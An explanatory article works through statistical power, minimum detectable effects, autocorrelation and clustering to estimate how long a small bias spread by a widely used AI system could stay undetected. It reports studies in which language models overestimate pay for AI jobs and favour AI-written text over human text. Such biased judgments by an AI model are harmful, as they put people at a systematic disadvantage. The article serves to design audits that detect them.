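# Statistical power and time of emergence: how long a small AI-caused bias could go undetected

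## What does it mean for an effect to be statistically invisible?

An effect is statistically invisible when it is real but too small, compared with the ordinary variation in the outcome, to show up in the available data. This matters for AI because a single system can influence millions of decisions about hiring, lending or purchases. Suppose such a system biases those decisions slightly in one direction, while each decision still looks reasonable. The totals change every year anyway, so people watching them can't tell that the system caused part of the change, and the bias could go undetected for years. Estimating how long takes some fairly simple statistics and a concept from climate science, the time of emergence, which is the date when a growing signal becomes distinguishable from natural variability.

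Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that incremental improvements in AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and nation-states without any abrupt loss of control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, ties them to the assumption that AI progress continues without interruption. The statistical problem would arise even if progress stopped, because a biased system could already be in wide use. Anthropic writes in its document on Claude's intended character that Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views "could have an outsized effect on society". Kulveit and colleagues argue that small shifts add up, but how small a shift can be before nobody can detect it is a separate question that can be answered numerically.

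### Systematic effects and noise

A systematic effect, or bias, shifts outcomes in the same direction on average. Random error raises some outcomes and lowers others, so it averages out over many outcomes. A loan officer who is strict on some days and generous on others adds random error. An officer who marks every applicant from one town down by two points adds a bias, and averaging over ten thousand of those applicants does not remove it.

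Language models supply good examples of bias in this sense. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to estimate the salaries of real jobs and compared the answers with U.S. labour records. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% on average for AI-related jobs and by 3.5% for closely matched other jobs. When the researchers changed only the job title, from the ordinary one to the AI-related one, the estimate rose by about 10%. All 11 models leaned the same way, so averaging over them does not remove the error. (These are errors in estimates. How much of such an error would reach an actual pay decision is another matter.)

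Scale makes this problem worse for an AI model than for human decision-makers. A thousand loan officers have different quirks, which partly cancel, but one model gives much the same answer to everyone who asks a similar question. This is why Anthropic describes Claude's responses as closer to policies than to individual choices.

Noise is the variation an outcome would show without the effect. It is usually measured by the standard deviation, σ, which is roughly the typical distance between an observation and the average.

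If a coin lands heads 51% of the time, the systematic effect is its bias of one percentage point relative to a fair coin. The noise is the randomness of each flip. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, every flip differs from the average by about 0.5, so σ is about 0.5, or 50 percentage points. On a single flip, the noise is therefore about fifty times as large as the effect.

Averaging over more flips reduces the noise. The share of heads in n flips has a standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, of σ/√n. For 1,000 flips, that is 0.5/√1,000, or about 1.6 percentage points, which is larger than the coin's 1-point tilt. This figure and the others for the 51% coin are calculated from the bell curve, not measured in an experiment.

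### False alarms and misses

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect, which here means that the coin is fair. The p-value is how often a fair coin would give a result at least as lopsided as the observed one. By convention, most researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below 5%, the significance level, and call the result statistically significant. With 1,000 flips, they would reject fairness only at 531 heads or more, or at 469 or fewer.

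The test can flag a fair coin as biased, which is a false alarm (type I error), or pass a biased coin as fair, which is a miss (type II error). The 5% level sets the rate of false alarms but not the rate of misses. Statistical power is the probability that the test detects a real effect of a given size, so a test with 80% power misses an effect of that size one time in five.

The 51% coin gives 510 heads in 1,000 flips on average, and a fair coin strays at least that far from 500 in more than half of all runs. In about a quarter of runs, the 51% coin gives more tails than heads. It lands outside the range from 470 to 530, and so triggers the test, about 10% of the time, compared with about 5% for a fair coin. With so small a difference between the two rates, the experiment is hardly worth running.

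Even when 1,000 flips produce a statistically significant result, that result exaggerates the coin's bias and sometimes gets its direction wrong. To count as significant, a run must show heads at least 53.1% of the time, which is three times the true tilt, or a similar excess of tails. About one in twenty of the significant runs would point towards tails (arithmetic). University of Virginia Library's *Assessing Type S and Type M Errors* explains these errors of sign and magnitude as common results of small samples and noisy measurements.

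### The minimum detectable effect

The smallest tilt that 1,000 flips could reliably reveal is called the minimum detectable effect. MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* defines it as the smallest true effect that will give a significant estimate with a probability equal to the study's power. At the usual settings of 5% significance and 80% power, it equals 2.8 standard errors.

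The 2.8 is the sum of two distances, 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors. An estimate must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. Estimates scatter around the true effect in a bell curve, so if the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors from zero, half of them would fall short. For 80% of them to be significant, the true effect must lie 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre.

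For 1,000 flips, 2.8 standard errors is 4.4 percentage points. The experiment has a good chance of detecting the bias of a coin that lands heads 54.4% of the time, but little chance if the coin lands heads 51% of the time. A power figure applies only to a particular effect size, even when that size isn't stated, so a study described as having 80% power may have 10% power to detect the effect that actually exists.

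To detect the 51% coin with 80% power, the one-percentage-point bias must be 2.8 times the standard error. That means 2.8 × 0.5/√n = 0.01, so √n = 140 and n = 19,600. More flips help because the extra heads from the bias grow faster than the random variation in the count. In 1,000 flips, the bias adds 10 heads on average, while chance typically moves the count by about 16. In 19,600 flips, the bias adds 196 heads and chance moves the count by about 70. The threshold for significance is then 9,938 heads. The biased coin averages 9,996 heads and reaches the threshold about four times in five.

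A minimum detectable effect describes what a design can be relied on to find, before anyone has collected the data. People often misread it as the smallest estimate that can be significant. With 19,600 flips, the minimum detectable effect is one percentage point, but a result of 50.8% heads would still be significant. MDRC notes more generally that estimates between 1.96 and 2.83 standard errors are significant despite lying below the minimum detectable effect.

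The coin is also an unusually easy case, because everyone knows that a fair one lands heads half the time. Nobody knows what share of loan applications an unbiased system would approve. An investigator would have to estimate that share from a comparison group, and the comparison group brings noise of its own. World Bank's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs* gives the formula for two groups:

minimum detectable effect = 2.8σ√(1/N_C + 1/N_T)

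N_C and N_T are the sizes of the comparison group and the affected group. For the same one-point tilt, the formula requires 39,200 observations in each group, or 78,400 in total (arithmetic).

### Absent, undetectable, unexamined

If nobody has reported a bias in a widely used system, the bias may not exist. It may also exist but be undetectable with the data at hand, like the bias of the 51% coin after 1,000 flips. Or it may be detectable, but nobody has run the test that would reveal it. Only the undetectable bias is statistically invisible in the strict sense. People often confuse these cases, most often by treating a non-significant result as proof that there is no effect.

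*How big a sample do I need?* describes a typical case. A researcher compares children's vocabulary in two groups of 10 families each and gets a p-value of .23, although earlier research indicates that there should be an effect. Most likely, the effect is fairly small and 10 families per group are far too few to detect it. Her result is compatible with both no effect and the effect she expected.

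No finite set of data can show that an effect is exactly zero, but a large one can show that the effect is smaller than some stated size. After 510 heads in 1,000 flips, the 95% confidence interval (the range of values that the data do not reject at the 5% level) runs from about 47.9% to 54.1%, so the coin could be fair, the 51% coin or more biased still. In *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023), 48 people flipped coins a total of 350,757 times. Heads came up 50.01% of the time, with an interval from 49.85% to 50.18%. If ordinary coins favour heads or tails at all, they do so by less than about a fifth of a percentage point.

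The same flips also showed a bias toward the side the coin started on. In 2007, Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery published a physical model predicting that a coin lands on its starting side about 51% of the time, because a slight wobble keeps that side facing up for more of the flight. Bartoš and colleagues recorded the starting side of every flip and found that ordinary coins landed on it 178,079 times, or 50.8% of the time. This bias of nearly one percentage point is about nine standard errors from chance (arithmetic).

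An effect that people could have detected becomes undetectable if they don't record the right data. The statistician Karl Pearson once flipped a coin 24,000 times and counted 12,012 tails. That count can't show the same-side bias if the starting side varied at random, because the bias would have favoured heads about half the time and tails the other half. If Pearson had also recorded the starting side, he would have had roughly a two-in-three chance of finding a bias of the size that Bartoš and colleagues measured (arithmetic). Because he didn't, no later analysis of his counts can recover it.

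Research on language models offers cases of the unexamined kind. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4 showed no bias on three leading benchmarks but showed bias on a new measure adapted from psychological tests of people. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) finds the same pattern in newer models, which often pass the standard tests easily but show pervasive biases when the test does not mention social categories outright. More data from the old benchmarks would not have revealed these biases.

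The experiment in Benk and Miller's *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) comes closest to Pearson's count of tails. In it, 290 people made decisions with AI support that either recommended an answer or was built around hypotheses for them to weigh. Performance was identical under the two designs, but the people who received recommendations decided on less evidence and made a different pattern of mistakes. Experts were as susceptible as novices. An auditor who compared only the scores would have concluded that the design made no difference.

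Outside the laboratory, too, data that omit a relevant variable can hide a bias. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) found that language models tend to prefer text written by language models to text written by people, and warned that even moderate discrimination of this kind could put human workers at a systematic disadvantage. Employment statistics that do not record who used a model to write an application could not reveal this bias, however many applicants they covered. Checking one decision at a time can also miss a bias. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) recommends audits across related decisions because minor disparities could compound. That study tested models instructed to play a given persona, not agents in actual use, so it supports running such audits but does not estimate what they would find.

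If a system's decisions behaved like coin flips, the standard error over a million of them would be 0.05 percentage points. A one-point bias would be twenty standard errors, and anyone who checked would find it. Such a bias can be undetectable, and not just unexamined, only if real decisions differ from coin flips. The two most important differences are that the unbiased rate is unknown and that real outcomes tend to be correlated.

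## How much data does it take to see a small effect?

The smaller a system's effect, the more data you need to detect it by comparing cases the system influenced with cases it didn't. The amount needed grows much faster than most people expect.

### The inverse-square law

The two-group formula given earlier becomes simpler when both groups contain n cases. Chance can push either group's average up or down, so the difference between them has a standard error of σ√(2/n), larger than the σ/√n of one group alone. For 80% power, the effect (written δ) must span 2.8 of these standard errors:

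δ = 2.8σ√(2/n)

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the sample size:

n = 2 × 2.8² × σ²/δ² ≈ 16σ²/δ² cases per group

The effect size is squared in the denominator of the sample size formula, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as much data, and detecting one a tenth as large takes a hundred times as much. Doubling the number of cases shrinks the minimum detectable effect by only 29%.

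For a yes-or-no outcome that occurs at rate p, σ² equals p(1 − p). If a lender approves 10% of applications and an AI system raises the rate to 11%, σ² is 0.0900 without the system and 0.0979 with it. Detecting this change requires n = 2.8² × (0.0900 + 0.0979)/0.01², or about 14,700 applications per group. The table gives the same calculation for other effects, all at 5% significance and 80% power.

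| Approval rate without the system | Approval rate with it | Difference | Cases per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 5 points | 680 |
| 10% | 12% | 2 points | 3,800 |
| 10% | 11% | 1 point | 14,700 |
| 10% | 10.5% | 0.5 points | 57,700 |
| 10% | 10.1% | 0.1 points | 1.4 million |

*Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, a table from the Medical Research Council's CBU in Cambridge, lists 201 cases per group for telling a 10% rate from a 20% rate, close to the 196 given by the formula above.

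A large lender could probably find two groups of 14,700 applications, but hardly any single lender could find two groups of 1.4 million. Even researchers tend to guess these numbers badly. In the survey reported in *Researchers' Intuitions About Power in Psychological Research*, 89% of 214 respondents overestimated the power of designs with a small expected effect, and 95% underestimated the sample that a small effect requires.

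A proportional effect is harder to detect when the outcome is rare. Detecting a 10% relative increase in a rate takes about 1,600 cases per group if the rate starts at 50%, 14,700 if it starts at 10%, and 163,000 if it starts at 1% (arithmetic). The number of cases needed rises with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Variance and significance in large-scale online services* (2016) describes it as a measure of how much information each observation gives about the mean. The coefficient is 1 for an outcome with a 50% rate, 3 for a 10% rate, and about 10 for a 1% rate. It is also about 10 for retail sales.

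### Twenty-five advertising experiments

The effects of online advertising are hard to measure precisely, even though a web publisher can choose at random who sees an ad, show it to millions of people and link each of them to their purchases. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analysed 25 such field experiments with major U.S. retailers and brokerages. Most reached millions of customers, and together they accounted for $2.8 million of advertising. The median confidence interval on the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. With an interval that wide, an advertiser who estimated that a campaign had exactly broken even could not rule out having lost or gained half of what it spent. Lewis and Rao concluded that an informative experiment can easily need more than 10 million person-weeks, where a person-week is one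 person observed for one week.

The effect of advertising is hard to measure because sales vary so much from person to person. Over a typical campaign, most people buy nothing from a given retailer and a few spend a lot, so the standard deviation of sales per person is about ten times the mean. In the working version of the paper, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), Lewis and Rao work through a representative campaign that costs 14 cents per person. Sales average $7 per person with a standard deviation of $75, and the retailer keeps half of each sale as gross profit. For a 25% return, the ads must raise sales by 35 cents per person, which brings in 17.5 cents of profit on the 14 cents spent.

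That 35 cents is a 5% increase in sales, which any retailer would welcome, but it is less than one two-hundredth of the standard deviation. If two million people took part, half of whom saw the ads, the effect would span 3.3 standard errors and the test would very probably find it. With 200,000 people it would span about one, and the test would miss it 74% of the time. (Lewis and Rao used a one-sided test here, which looks only for a gain and is a little easier to pass.)

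An advertiser also wants to know whether the ads were profitable, which takes more data than finding that they had some effect. The campaign breaks even at 28 cents of extra sales and earns a 25% return at 35 cents, so telling that return from no return means detecting a difference of 7 cents. That is a fifth of 35 cents, so by the formula above it needs 25 times the data, or 18 million people per group instead of 720,000 (arithmetic).

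The real campaigns were about as underpowered. Of the 25 that Lewis and Rao examined, 10 had enough power to establish reliably whether the ads had any effect, and 3 could reliably distinguish a 50% return from a 0% return. None could reliably distinguish 10% from 0%, and even the most powerful experiment would have had to be seven times larger to do so.

A cheap campaign can be worth paying for even if its effect is far too small to measure. It pays off if the effect is worth more than its cost, which is 14 cents, but measuring the effect means distinguishing it from noise of $75. The same reasoning applies to a harmful bias in an AI system. Once the system is in use, applying the bias adds no expense, so there is no reason to expect the bias to be large enough to detect.

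A World Bank commentary on the advertising study applies the same problem to firms' management practices. Sales and profits vary so much that a single firm may be unable to tell whether a new practice works, even if the practice has very high returns. Such a firm is also unlikely to notice from its own results that a tool it bought is slightly biased.

Comparing people who happened to see an ad with people who didn't, without assigning them at random, wouldn't solve the advertiser's problem. The representative campaign explains only about 0.0005% of the variation in sales. Advertisers aim ads at people who are already likely to buy, and if that targeting explained even 0.01% of the variation, the resulting bias would be much larger than the effect of the ads. Lewis and Rao quote the president of comScore, a data provider, who used this kind of comparison to report a 300% improvement from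 advertising. Bias from targeting is systematic, so more data doesn't reduce it. Comparing firms that adopted an AI system with firms that didn't has the same problem, because the two groups probably differed beforehand.

Collecting data for longer helps only if the effect lasts. Lewis and Rao show that adding another week of data weakens the test when that week's effect is less than half the average of the weeks before it, because the week then adds more noise than signal. The effect of an ad fades, so short windows suit it. A bias built into a system that stays in use doesn't fade like this, so in that respect it is easier to detect.

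### What low power does to significant results

A small study that misses a small effect does little harm if readers treat it as uninformative. Small studies that do reach significance are more misleading because their estimates exaggerate the effect, as the significant runs of the 51% coin did. Anyone who publishes or acts only on significant results therefore selects exaggerated estimates, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse.

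Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, use two measures of how low power distorts significant estimates. The type M (magnitude) error is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. The type S (sign) error rate is the probability that a significant estimate has the wrong sign.

Gelman and Carlin examine a 2013 paper by Durante, Arsena and Griskevicius, which reported that women at different points in the menstrual cycle differed by 17 percentage points in their voting preferences before the 2012 U.S. presidential election. The p-value was .035, which implies a standard error of about 8.1 points. Support for Obama in the polls moved by only 7 points over the whole campaign, so Gelman and Carlin took 2 points as the largest plausible true difference. With that standard error, an estimate has to reach about 16 points in either direction to be significant,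 which is eight times a true difference of 2. If the true difference were 2 points, the study would have had 6% power, its significant results would overstate the difference by a factor of 9.7 on average, and 24% of them would have the wrong sign.

The calculation depends on the assumed true effect, which has to come from outside the study, and a critic could dispute the 2 points assumed here. Gelman and Carlin recommend trying a range, as they do for a study of 2,972 people which found that the share of daughters was 8 percentage points higher among the most attractive parents than among other parents. Earlier research on sex ratios suggests a true difference well under 1 point. If it were a full point, significant results would be about 8 times too large and 19% of them would have the wrong sign. If it were 0.1 points, they would be 77 times too large and nearly half would have the wrong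 sign. Detecting a true difference of 0.1 points with 80% power would take about 3.9 million parents in each group (arithmetic).

Well-powered studies mostly avoid exaggerated estimates and wrong signs. At 80% power, statistically significant estimates are on average only 12% too large, and about one in a million has the wrong sign. At 50% power they are on average about 1.4 times too large, and at 10% power about 3.7 times (arithmetic).

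Exaggerated estimates also lead researchers to make follow-up studies too small. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes a small trial that reports a hazard ratio of 0.65, meaning that patients on the drug suffer the bad outcome at 65% of the usual rate. The researchers use that figure to plan a confirmatory trial with 500 patients. The true ratio is 0.92, so the new trial finds nothing significant and everyone concludes that the first result failed to replicate. Under the inverse-square law, applied to the logarithms of the ratios, the second trial needed about 27 times as many patients, or roughly 13,000 (calculated here).

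In a similar case from website design, Biswas, Abell and Chacko reported in 2023 that rounding the corners of square buttons raised the click-through rate by 55%. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues ran high-powered tests of the same change and found little or no effect (*Power Analysis is Essential*, 2025).

The same sequence could easily happen with a biased AI system. A small audit finds a large bias, a larger audit designed to detect a bias of that size finds nothing significant, and people conclude that the system is fair when it has a real bias a tenth as large as the first audit found.

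The fields that would have to detect AI's effects on work and politics have a poor record on statistical power. Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Political Science Research is Greatly Underpowered*, collected 16,649 hypothesis tests from political science and neighbouring fields and calculated each test's power to detect the average effect in its own literature. Median power was about 10%, and only about one test in ten reached 80%. Among the significant results, 15% had the opposite sign to the average for their literature, and the rest were typically three times too large. The version that the *Journal of Politics* published in 2026 gives the same figures for power. These power estimates are generous, because the averages come from published results that are probably inflated. When the researchers multiplied every assumed effect by five, a third of the tests still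 had less than 50% power. Power varied widely between research areas and was high in some.

Statistical power is little better in economics. Ioannidis, Stanley and Doucouliagos (2017) examined 64,076 estimates and concluded that median power was 18% or less and that nearly 80% of reported effects were exaggerated, typically by a factor of two. A separate study of 31 leading journals put median power at 7%, according to its abstract, which is quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Department of Uh-Oh, economic research edition* (2024).

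*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that Gelman and Carlin's measures help little with designing a study or interpreting its results. It recommends testing against the smallest effect that would matter and correcting estimates directly for selection. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, says he wouldn't typically use the tools himself, because he doesn't want to summarise evidence by statistical significance at all. Both sides accept that selecting significant results inflates effect estimates, but they disagree about which statistics researchers should report.

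### When a small effect matters

One might object that an effect so hard to detect can't be important. Large samples strengthen this objection, because with enough data almost any difference becomes statistically significant, even one too small to matter. Gelman and Carlin mention the standard textbook example, a risk ratio of 1.003 with a standard error of 0.001. The estimate is three standard errors from no effect, but if the original risk was 10%, it means only three extra cases per 10,000 people.

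The objection is right for a single decision. A loan officer who handles 500 applications a year with a bias of 0.1 percentage points changes one outcome every two years. A system that handles 10 million applications a year with the same bias changes 10,000 outcomes a year, all in the same direction. Likewise, the 35 cents in the advertising example is negligible for one shopper but adds up to $350,000 in sales over a million shoppers.

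A small bias can also matter to one person who meets it repeatedly. Suppose a job applicant has a 10% chance of an offer from each employer, and a biased screening tool lowers it to 9%. If the applicant tries 20 employers who decide independently, the chance of getting no offers rises from 12% (0.90^20) to 15% (0.91^20).

So a small effect matters when many decisions repeat it. But repetition also produces data, and on paper 10 million decisions are plenty. If the system made half of them and people made the other half, the minimum detectable effect at a 10% approval rate would be about 0.05 points, and an investigator would easily find a bias of 0.1 points. (An auditor with direct access to the system could use far fewer cases by submitting each one twice with a single detail changed.)

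As a system takes over more decisions, fewer are left to compare it with. If it makes 99% of them, only 100,000 cases remain, and the noise in that small group limits the whole test. The minimum detectable effect rises to about 0.27 points, and the test would find the 0.1-point bias less than one time in five, although the bias alters 9,900 outcomes a year (arithmetic). These figures are optimistic, because they treat every decision as independent, and decisions made in the same firm or country usually aren't.

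## Why can a very large dataset still miss a small effect?

A dataset of a million records can contain no more information than a few hundred independent ones. The formulas so far have divided σ by √n, which is correct only if the noise in each observation is independent. Observations can share noise because they follow each other in time, come from the same firm or were collected by the same faulty survey, and averaging does not remove the shared part.

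### Observations that follow each other in time

Unemployment in March is usually close to unemployment in February, because most people who were out of work in February still are. The March figure therefore adds little new information. The autocorrelation, φ, is the correlation between one observation and the next. In the simplest model, called AR(1), each month's deviation from the average is a fraction φ of the previous month's deviation plus a new shock. The correlation between values two months apart is then φ², between values three months apart φ³, and so on.

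To find how much this widens the standard error of an average, add up the correlations between one month and all the others. A month in the middle of a long record has a correlation of φ with each of its two neighbours and φ² with each of the two months beyond them. The sum 1 + 2(φ + φ² + φ³ + …) equals (1 + φ)/(1 − φ). The variance of the average is larger than σ²/n by this factor, so

effective sample size = n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ)

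Ten years of monthly data contain 120 values. If the correlation φ between successive months is 0.5, they are equivalent to 40 independent values, and at φ = 0.9 to about 6. The smallest shift from a known level that a test would reliably detect is 0.26σ if the months are independent, 0.44σ at φ = 0.5 and 1.1σ at φ = 0.9 (arithmetic). At φ = 0.9, a shift as large as σ, the typical deviation of the series from its average, could go unnoticed for a decade.

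The factor for an average also applies to trends in very long records. *Effect of persistence on trend detection via regression* (Matalas and Sankarasubramanian, 2003) shows that autocorrelation in such records multiplies the variance of a fitted slope by 3 at φ = 0.5 and by 19 at φ = 0.9. In a record of 100 values, the factors are 2.9 and 13.8.

Collecting the data more often may add little information. Suppose a statistical office published the series with φ = 0.5 every day instead of every month, and the daily values followed the same process. Ten years would give about 3,650 values, but each would be so strongly correlated with the one before (φ ≈ 0.98) that together they would be equivalent to only 42 independent observations, compared with 40 for the monthly series (arithmetic).

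Analysts who ignore autocorrelation get false alarms instead of misses. Kirchner (2001), in *Data Analysis Toolkit #11*, a set of teaching notes on environmental data, simulated series of 100 points with no trend and tested them for one at the 5% level. The test found a trend about 30% of the time when the autocorrelation was 0.5, and more than half the time when it was 0.9. Longer series make the problem worse, because the calculated standard error shrinks faster than the real one. Correcting for autocorrelation avoids the false alarms but makes the standard error larger, so the test misses small real effects.

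### Quantities that drift

Some quantities, such as a share price index, have no fixed level to return to. Each day's value of the index is roughly the previous day's value plus a small average change, called the drift, plus a random change. Sampling a series like this more often doesn't improve the estimate of the drift, because the average yearly change over T years is the last value minus the first, divided by T, and every value in between cancels out. However many observations there are, the standard error of this estimate is σ/√T, where σ is the standard deviation of one year's change.

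Suppose the standard deviation of yearly returns is 20 percentage points, which is roughly right for a stock market. After ten years, the standard error of the average yearly return is 6.3 points, whether the analyst has ten yearly returns or 2,500 daily ones. Reducing it to one point would take 400 years of data.

Frequent sampling does improve the estimate of σ. Ten yearly returns give σ to within about 22%, and 2,500 daily returns give it to within about 1.4%, if σ stays constant (arithmetic). So if trading software made prices swing more widely, daily data could reveal the change fairly soon, although volatility also changes for many other reasons. But if the software slightly changed the average growth rate of prices, only a longer record would help.

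### When distant values stay correlated

The effective sample size formula assumes that correlations fade quickly. At φ = 0.5, the correlation between values ten months apart is only 0.001. Some series have long-term persistence, meaning that correlations fade much more slowly and values far apart in time are still correlated. A river with this property can have several wet decades in a row without any change in climate.

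Cohn and Lins (2005), in *Nature's style*, tested how persistence affects the search for trends. They measured its strength with a parameter d, which is 0 for a series without persistence and must stay below 0.5 for a series with a stable average. For a 663-year record of the Nile's flow, d is 0.39. In their simulated records with no trend, the ordinary trend test gave a significant result about half the time when d was about 0.35. A test that allowed for AR(1) autocorrelation did better, but at d = 0.4 it still gave five times as many false alarms as it should have.

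They also ran eight versions of the test on northern hemisphere temperatures from 1856 to 2002. All eight gave nearly the same warming, about 0.005°C a year, but the p-value was about 2 in 10²⁷ if the yearly deviations were independent and 7% if they had both short-term and long-term persistence. The significance of a trend therefore depends heavily on what the analyst assumes about the noise. The test uses one temperature series and no physics, so it cannot settle what caused the warming, but there is much other evidence about the cause.

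Long-term persistence also makes the effective sample much smaller. If the correlation between neighbouring months is 0.5 but the series follows fractional Gaussian noise, a standard model of persistence, 120 monthly values are equivalent to about 7 independent ones, instead of 40 under AR(1). A century of monthly values is equivalent to 19 instead of 400 (own calculation). Matalas and Sankarasubramanian found the same pattern for trends. At a correlation of 0.5, long-term persistence inflates the variance of the estimated slope by a factor of 5 in a record of 100 values and by almost 20 in a record of 1,000, while under AR(1) the factor never exceeds 3.

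When Cohn and Lins wrote, researchers still disagreed about whether natural records have long-term persistence, half a century after the hydrologist Harold Hurst proposed it. Short records can't settle the question. Cohn and Lins cite a study of American rivers in which long-term persistence and ordinary short-lived correlation explained the data equally well. Someone looking for the effect of an AI system in ten years of economic data would have the same difficulty, and would have to rely on an assumption to choose between 40 effective observations and 7.

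### When the adopter is the unit

Decisions also share noise when the same organisation makes them. Applicants to one bank face the same credit policy, regional economy and managers, so their outcomes are more alike than those of applicants to different banks. Each bank is then a cluster, and the intracluster correlation, ρ, is the share of total variance that comes from differences between clusters.

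Suppose there are G clusters with m decisions in each. The variance of the overall average has two parts:

ρσ²/G + (1 − ρ)σ²/(Gm)

The first part comes from differences between clusters and doesn't depend on m. The second comes from differences between individual decisions and shrinks toward zero as m grows. The total variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times σ²/(Gm), the variance for independent decisions. Statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing the number of decisions by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which can't exceed G/ρ however large m becomes.

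Suppose 20 lenders each handle 50,000 applications, a million in total, with an average approval rate of 10%. Suppose also that ρ, the correlation between outcomes at the same lender, is 0.01, so the lenders' own approval rates typically lie about 3 points from the average. The design effect is then 501, and the million applications give only as much information as 1,996 independent ones. If ten of the lenders adopt an AI system, the minimum detectable effect is 3.8 percentage points, compared with 0.17 if all the applications were independent. Ten times as many applications per lender would leave it at 3.8 points, while twice as many lenders would lower it to 2.7 (arithmetic).

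The correlation makes a small effect harder to detect because each lender adopts the system for all its applications at once. If every lender instead sent a random half of its applications to the system, its own policy and region would affect both halves equally and cancel out in the comparison. The unit of comparison would then be the individual decision. When a whole firm or country switches at once, the unit is the adopter, so a country that introduces one system throughout its public administration on one date counts as one adopter, even if the system makes millions of decisions.

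Comparing each adopter with its own past removes the fixed differences between adopters. Economists do this with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that adopted something with the change over the same period in places that did not. The remaining noise consists of local ups and downs that last for years.

Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004), in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, showed that the usual differences-in-differences method can often find effects that don't exist, even in a large dataset. They took the wages of about 540,000 American women from 1979 to 1999 and invented laws, each taking effect in 25 randomly chosen states in a random year from 1985 to 1995. The method found a significant effect on wages for 67.5% of these laws, whereas a sound test would have found one for about 5%. Most of the false effects were between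 1% and 3% of wages, a size that a reader would find believable.

Treating every woman as an independent observation caused part of the problem. When Bertrand and colleagues allowed for the correlation between women in the same state and year, the false alarm rate fell to 44%. The rest of the problem came from the correlation between one year and the next. When they tested invented laws that switched on and off at random from year to year, the rate fell to 5%. An ordinary law stays in force once passed, so its timing can easily line up with a slow local rise or fall in wages. The same can happen when a firm buys an AI system and keeps it.

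Correcting for AR(1) autocorrelation reduced the false alarm rate only to 24%. In these wage data, the correlation was 0.51 between neighbouring years, 0.44 between years two apart and 0.33 between years three apart, whereas AR(1) would have given 0.26 and 0.13 for the last two. Averaging all the years before the law into one figure and all the years after it into another worked well, even with as few as ten states.

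A test with the right false-alarm rate can still miss a small effect. Bertrand and colleagues simulated state wages with the same variance as real wages and an autocorrelation of 0.8, then added a true effect of 2%. Even a test that used the exact correlation structure, which no real analyst knows, detected the effect only 32.5% of the time. From that rate, the minimum detectable effect works out to about 3.7% of wages, even with 50 states and 21 years of data.

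Researchers had mostly overlooked these problems. Bertrand and colleagues reviewed 92 difference-in-differences papers published in six economics journals between 1990 and 2000. Of these, 80 used data more detailed than the level at which the policy varied, and 36 of those 80 dealt with the resulting correlation. Correlation over time could have been a problem in 65 of the papers, and five of those tried to correct for it.

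### When a few clusters carry the estimate

A study can cover many clusters and still depend on two or three of them. In *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026) examined an index from OECD.AI, the OECD's policy observatory on AI, that uses LinkedIn data to compare growth in the hiring of people with AI skills with growth in all hiring. They combined the index with employment figures for 24 European countries from 2019 to 2024, for a total of 144 country-years. Within a country, employment growth was 0.47 percentage points lower when the index was one standard deviation higher (95% confidence interval −0.97 to +0.02).

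Bertamini and colleagues estimated how many countries effectively determined this estimate by calculating each country's share of the total influence on it, squaring the shares, adding them up and taking the inverse. This effective number of clusters would have been 24 if all 24 countries had had equal influence. It was 2.3, because Estonia alone had 61% of the influence. Estonia's index in 2019 was 4.6 standard deviations above the average. Leaving out Estonia changes the estimate from −0.47 to −0.73, and leaving out Türkiye instead changes it to −0.35.

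With so few effective clusters, the multiplier of 2.8 standard errors is too small. An analyst has to estimate the noise from how much the clusters differ from one another, which works quite well with 24 clusters. Two clusters give only one difference, which may be small by luck, so the threshold for significance has to be much higher to keep false alarms at 5%. With one cluster there is no difference to measure, so nobody can tell an effect from that cluster's own noise. Using Student's t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom instead of the bell curve raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 4.3 with three clusters and 12.7 with two. The threshold rises without limit as the number of clusters approaches one.

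The table applies this to the European data, where the standard error was 0.24 points. The floors for 24 and 2.3 clusters come from Bertamini and colleagues, and the others are calculated with their formula.

| Effective clusters | Standard errors the effect must span | Minimum detectable effect, in points of employment growth |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2.9 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 1.29 |
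| 2.3 | 8.9 | 2.13 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 3.39 |

The floor of 2.13 points is more than four times the estimate of 0.47. Adding observations from the same few countries may not lower it, but adding countries or spreading influence more evenly among them could. The problem is milder for the lenders, because with 20 equally influential lenders the multiplier is about 3.0, which raises the minimum detectable effect from 3.8 points to 4.0 (arithmetic).

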